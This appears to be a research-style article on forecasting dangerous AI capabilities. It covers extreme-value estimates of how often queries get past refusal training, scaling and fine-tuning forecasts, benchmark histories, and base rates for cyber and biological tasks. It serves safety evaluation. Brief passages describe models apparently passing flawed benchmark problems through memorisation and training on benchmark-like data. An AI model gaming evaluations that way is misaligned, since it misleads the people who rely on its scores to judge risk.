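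Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 has at least 0.06%, and one in 100,000 has at least 0.28%. If the true tail is heavier than a Gumbel tail, these forecasts will be too low. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, and the test may be too small to have reached the tail.

In tests on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution, so they are better suited to safety decisions. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which the researchers could compute without repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment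 with sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, with the same model and source of queries. The forecast does not cover new models or attackers who adapt. Because the tested models were trained to refuse such requests, the results are also better evidence of how well that training holds than of what the models can do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecast from methods that precisely estimate the probability of a single rare event.

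### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address the problem of all-zero scores more directly. They found that fine-tuning models on a task made scores start rising at an earlier stage of development, in models that could not yet do the task from a prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began even earlier. Evaluators could therefore measure this shift for several amounts of data and extrapolate to the point at which models will do the task without fine-tuning.

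They describe the score as flat until the pre-training loss L falls to some value E, after which it rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at the floor and A is the slope. With D fine-tuning examples, the point where the rise begins is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit k, α and C to the fine-tuned models, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

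They fitted the curves to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during training, and used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to check the result. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the stronger copies to see how early the method would have worked:

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked, in training compute |
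|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a task where every available model scored near zero. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16%. The method predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but the researchers could not check this. An error of 0.1 in the loss is substantial here, since the predicted point was only 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model but would require more than four times as many parameters.

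This is the most useful of these methods for dangerous capabilities, because it can start from models that fail every attempt. Developers who fine-tune a model on proxy tasks to help show that it lacks a dangerous capability already collect some of the necessary data. If the fine-tuned model scores above zero, that is a warning about later models as well as the present one.

But Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect, and they doubt it will work as well for agents, which must combine many skills. Their models differed mainly in size and amount of training text, so they warn that the predictions may not carry over to models with a different design or training method.

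### Predicting later agents from earlier ones

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the best agents of any developer. They compared six methods on the past results of 38 models and chose one that needs only public information. It has two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. In most comparisons, release date predicted the scores of leading models better than training compute did, probably because it also reflects improvements in method.

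Two sets of forecasts made in February 2025 cover January 2026. The low set assumes a simple agent, and the high set uses the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Expected date of a 90% score (high forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 |

For RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

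The forecast for SWE-bench Verified did fairly well, and is apparently the one that the Frontier Model Forum called largely correct. But OpenAI's audit found roughly 82 of the problems flawed, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. A score of 87% therefore requires passing some flawed problems, and GPT-5.2 passed at least one of those with the help of memory. So the forecast did not entirely predict ability, even though it got the score largely right.

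The RE-Bench forecast is much harder to prove wrong because its 95% interval for when agents would reach expert level runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

When Pimpale and colleagues made these forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public agent. If every earlier agent had scored zero, the S-curve would have had no unique fit. They had checked the method only on tests such as exam questions and instruction-following, not on agents, and some of the checks covered as little as two months.

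Elicitation had a large effect on the forecast dates. With the simple agent, the forecast for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028 instead of March 2026. The researchers warned that their forecasts could be too low, because most of their data came from before models were trained to reason at length.

### How regular is the scaling of task scores?

All the methods for predicting the performance of stronger models depend on a regular relationship between training and task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how task scores change as pre-training loss falls. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted the data closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

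This is a serious problem for anyone who applies one law to every task, but the other 61% may still be predictable with a different curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries this by training a neural network to predict later scores from earlier scores and the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. However, a low average error on tasks with ordinary scores is weak evidence that the network could predict when a score will rise above zero.

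*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues for simple scaling laws. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks followed a power law in training compute. The PassUntil law is similar but uses model size instead of compute. The result requires a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, although the paper also extends the law to other ratios. This finding need not contradict Lourie and colleagues, since regular trends are easier to find when one team controls the whole series of models.

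Later papers support this reading. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that better metrics reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity. It cites evidence that pre-training loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as long as the training data stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that nobody had tested the earlier laws on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Performance on dangerous agent tasks is even harder to measure as a loss on a known answer.

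### Within one family and across changes in training

The methods differ in what they allow to change between the data and the forecast:

| Method | What must stay the same | What may change | If every recorded attempt failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil | training data and design | model size | no usable forecast |
| pass@k extrapolation | model and type of problem | number of attempts | predicts zero |
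| Extreme values | model and source of queries | number of queries | works if testers can still measure the small probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | training data and design | size and length of training | works if fine-tuning lifts the score |
| Release date and rating | benchmark and level of elicitation | developer, design and training | no unique fit |

A forecast for a hazardous agent task usually has to allow for everything in the third column, because the next model may have new training data, more reinforcement learning and better tools, and an attacker may run it many times. The jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 on the addition task shows how much a change in training can improve performance. A trend line fitted to smaller versions of V3 would have predicted how well a larger V3 could do, but it would have missed the improvement in R1.

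Only the method based on release dates covers such changes, and it needs earlier agents with scores above zero. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also works with models from many sources. It estimates the high end of the performance that models reach after further training at a given compute budget, and checks whether that limit stays stable over time. The high end matters more for safety than the average, because an attacker will choose the best model available.

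Forecasts within one model family can still be useful if developers assume that the first success will probably come sooner than predicted. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, forecasting across a 1.9- to 4.3-fold increase in compute, as Snell and colleagues did, would give between 8 and 19 months of warning. Any improvement in training methods or agent software during that time would shorten the warning.

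## Benchmarks that rose from near zero, 2023 to 2026

Developers can also forecast from the history of other tests by counting how often scores on a benchmark rose from near zero to a substantial level within 18 months. On four of the best-known benchmarks since 2023, scores passed 50% in that time.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores | Time to a score above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 1.96%, October 2023 | 62% on the Verified subset, February 2025 | at most 16 months |
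| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles on coloured grids) | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026; 90.4%, July 2026 | at most 9 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 31%, then 38%; on the corrected set 75%, 88% and, in September 2026, 97.6% | at most a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 0.50%, March 2026 | 1.5%, June; 7.8% and 30.2%, July; 62.7%, September | at most 6 months |

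The times are upper limits because they end at the first score above 50% in the table, and a model may have passed 50% earlier.

Early progress on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to later progress. About two months after launch, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the record at 1.5%. A forecaster who extended that growth rate would have predicted less than 10% for early September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

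The scoring rule squares an agent's efficiency, which makes this curve steeper. But models also got further into the games, and Opus 5 finished five public ones that no earlier model had beaten.

### What produced the rises

ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark and the first in its series, is the clearest case of scores rising because of a new training method. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how scores stayed low for five years while developers mainly trained larger models on more text. They rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. In 2022, a tester could have correctly predicted that larger versions of the same models would keep failing, but a prediction that AI in general would keep failing would have proved wrong within three years.

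Training on similar tasks may explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-2. The test puzzles are private, but a developer can have a model generate millions of similar ones, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

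A leak is less likely to explain the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. GPT-5.2 Pro had also scored higher on the withheld problems.

Epoch's corrections account for some of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about 18 of the 48 problems, and Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. If no correct answer could have passed on those 19, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 60% of the sound problems, and more than half of the rise from its 38% to GPT-5.5's 75% came from the corrections.

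But the repairs cannot explain the whole rise. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Adjusting for flawed problems in the same way would raise that score to 16% at most. A few months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set.

On SWE-bench, better scaffolding nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the Verified subset. The task set had also changed. The 1.96% score was on the original collection, which includes many flawed problems that the Verified subset leaves out.

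Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% less than two months later. Anthropic has not explained the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. If they are the cause, the gain may be narrower than the score suggests.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on 3 September. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises the history when the conversation gets too long.

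OpenAI had made the case for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

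For Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, Astra's scores on the two harnesses differed by 80 points. Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Maximum effort was the cheapest of the six effort settings on both harnesses.

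The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts it if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

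The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but because attackers don't have to use it, the higher score is also useful as a guide to what a model can do with good equipment.

A tester also can't measure a harness's effect once and apply it to every low score, because the same harness can raise one zero score and leave another unchanged. In earlier tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one public game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

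### Which benchmarks become famous

Every benchmark in the opening table was screened before any model was tested on it. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public attempted each of 414 candidate games, and a game was considered for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. The screening was also meant to reject levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Ordinary people could finish the resulting games in about 20 minutes. SWE-bench's problems similarly came with fixes that programmers had already written, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems came with answers.

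A low score on such a benchmark shows a gap between AI and people on tasks that are known to be possible. Not all hazardous tasks are known to be possible. People have broken into company networks many times, but perhaps nobody has carried out a particular novel attack that worries a developer.

Publicity also skews the sample after publication. A benchmark on which scores rise from 3% to 85% makes the news, while one on which they rise from 3% to 6% tends to be forgotten. Any list of famous benchmarks will therefore include too many on which scores rose quickly.

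ARC-AGI-1 is an exception, and it is famous partly because scores on it rose slowly. About 18 months after its release, the best result was still around 20%, from a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Systems first scored above 50% on the private test set in 2024, by continuing to train on the examples in each puzzle.

Scores on some newer tests, such as ActiveVision and the Elite level of FrontierCyber, are still low, but it is too early to count these tests as barriers. Their 18 months are not over, so their results are censored in an 18-month base rate.

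### Two of 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were unsolved in August 2026, so no known solution guaranteed that they could be solved. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one try at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

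Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, one of them in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. Those four successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so all of them would have failed under the benchmark's $300 limit. The other problems remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts, but most had received only two to five. If Astra fails a problem in all three attempts, its true success rate on that problem could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The further attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

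The requirement to use Lean may also hide some mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model could find the main idea for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every solution anyone has found, with or without AI. By 29 October, within two months of the benchmark's publication, 17 of its 68 problems (25%) had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The best official score was still Astra's 3%, because outside solutions don't count towards it. That score was therefore a poor guide to how soon many of the problems would be solved.

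Epoch created the benchmark partly because AI companies announce the open problems their models solve but disclose little about which others they tried or how much they spent. A fixed list of problems puts the failures on record too.

### How forecasters did

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey on AI progress, the median expert expected a 2026 score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. A model has reached 33% on an earlier set of problems. The comparison is rough because the two sets may differ in difficulty and models are more likely to have seen older problems in training, but the forecast was probably too low.

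Before the launch, ARC Prize also wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, with models needing many more actions than a person even in games they could finish. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. If that is right, a model's inefficient play in games it barely understands does not reliably predict how efficiently it will play once it understands them.

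The forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out much better, but models already scored about 60% when the researchers made it.

A simpler method, counting the problems that any model had solved in any run, would have done well on FrontierMath Tier 4. This count can exceed the record score because separate runs can solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

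Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the best score in a single run had been 19%, although models had collectively solved 13 of the 48 problems (27%). GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31%, and its new solutions raised the collective total to 17 problems (35%). GPT-5.4 Pro later set the next record of 38%. Both times, the collective share was slightly below the next record.

Two successful predictions are too few to establish a rule, and the method predicts zero when no model has solved anything. But it takes little effort, and testers of dangerous capabilities could use it by pooling successes across models and runs instead of publishing only the best model's score.

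### A base rate for dangerous tasks

All four benchmarks in the table rose from near zero to above 50% within 18 months. Adding ARC-AGI-1 makes the share four out of five. Even if these five were a random sample, the true share could be as low as 34%, at 95% confidence.

These benchmarks are not a random sample, and correcting for how they became well known could change the result a lot. Suppose a benchmark whose scores shoot up is four times as likely to become well known as one whose scores stay low. If scores shot up on four out of five well-known benchmarks, they did so on only half of all benchmarks that began near zero. If it is ten times as likely, the share drops to 29%. Nobody has measured this factor. Doing so would require a list of every benchmark that began near zero, including the forgotten ones.

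The same question applies to single problems. After GPT-5.2 Pro's run, 31 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 had not been solved by any model. The corrected set has 43 problems, down from the original 50, and Astra solved all but one. Even if the seven missing problems and the one Astra failed were all among those 31, Astra solved at least 23 of them less than a year after GPT-5.2 Pro's run. Some of the 23 had probably gone unsolved only because they were faulty. Tier 4 is also one of the benchmarks that models went on to mostly solve, so its unsolved problems may not be typical of those in other benchmarks.

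Roughly even odds therefore seem a reasonable starting point for a benchmark that people can solve, computers can mark and developers want to do well on. The estimate should change if one of these conditions does not hold.

Automatic marking matters because of how developers train reasoning models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that these models can automate a field if they know enough about it and it gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Much of hacking meets both conditions, since an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. Hacking also draws on programming skills that developers are already working hard to improve. The base rate should therefore carry over fairly well to cyberattacks, and the first successes on AISI's ranges fit this.

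Laboratory work with dangerous organisms is different because an experiment can take weeks to show whether a step worked, much of the necessary skill is manual, and responsible developers have no reason to train models to make weapons. A forecaster should start well below even odds there, though the record of these benchmarks is not enough to determine how far below. General improvements in reasoning may still help with planning and troubleshooting.

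It is unclear how far progress in mathematics carries over to other fields. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he found working with Claude. Independent mathematicians used several programs to check the proof's 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the result could be a sign of very general intelligence, or that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

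These benchmarks differ from a dangerous-capability test in two ways, which shift the estimate in opposite directions. All four benchmarks in the table began slightly above zero, so some model could already do some of the tasks. Models may have further to go on a test where none has ever succeeded. But an attacker needs much less than a 50% success rate. Astra's official score of 3% on the Erdős problems included solutions to two previously open questions, and a dangerous task may require only one success in a campaign.
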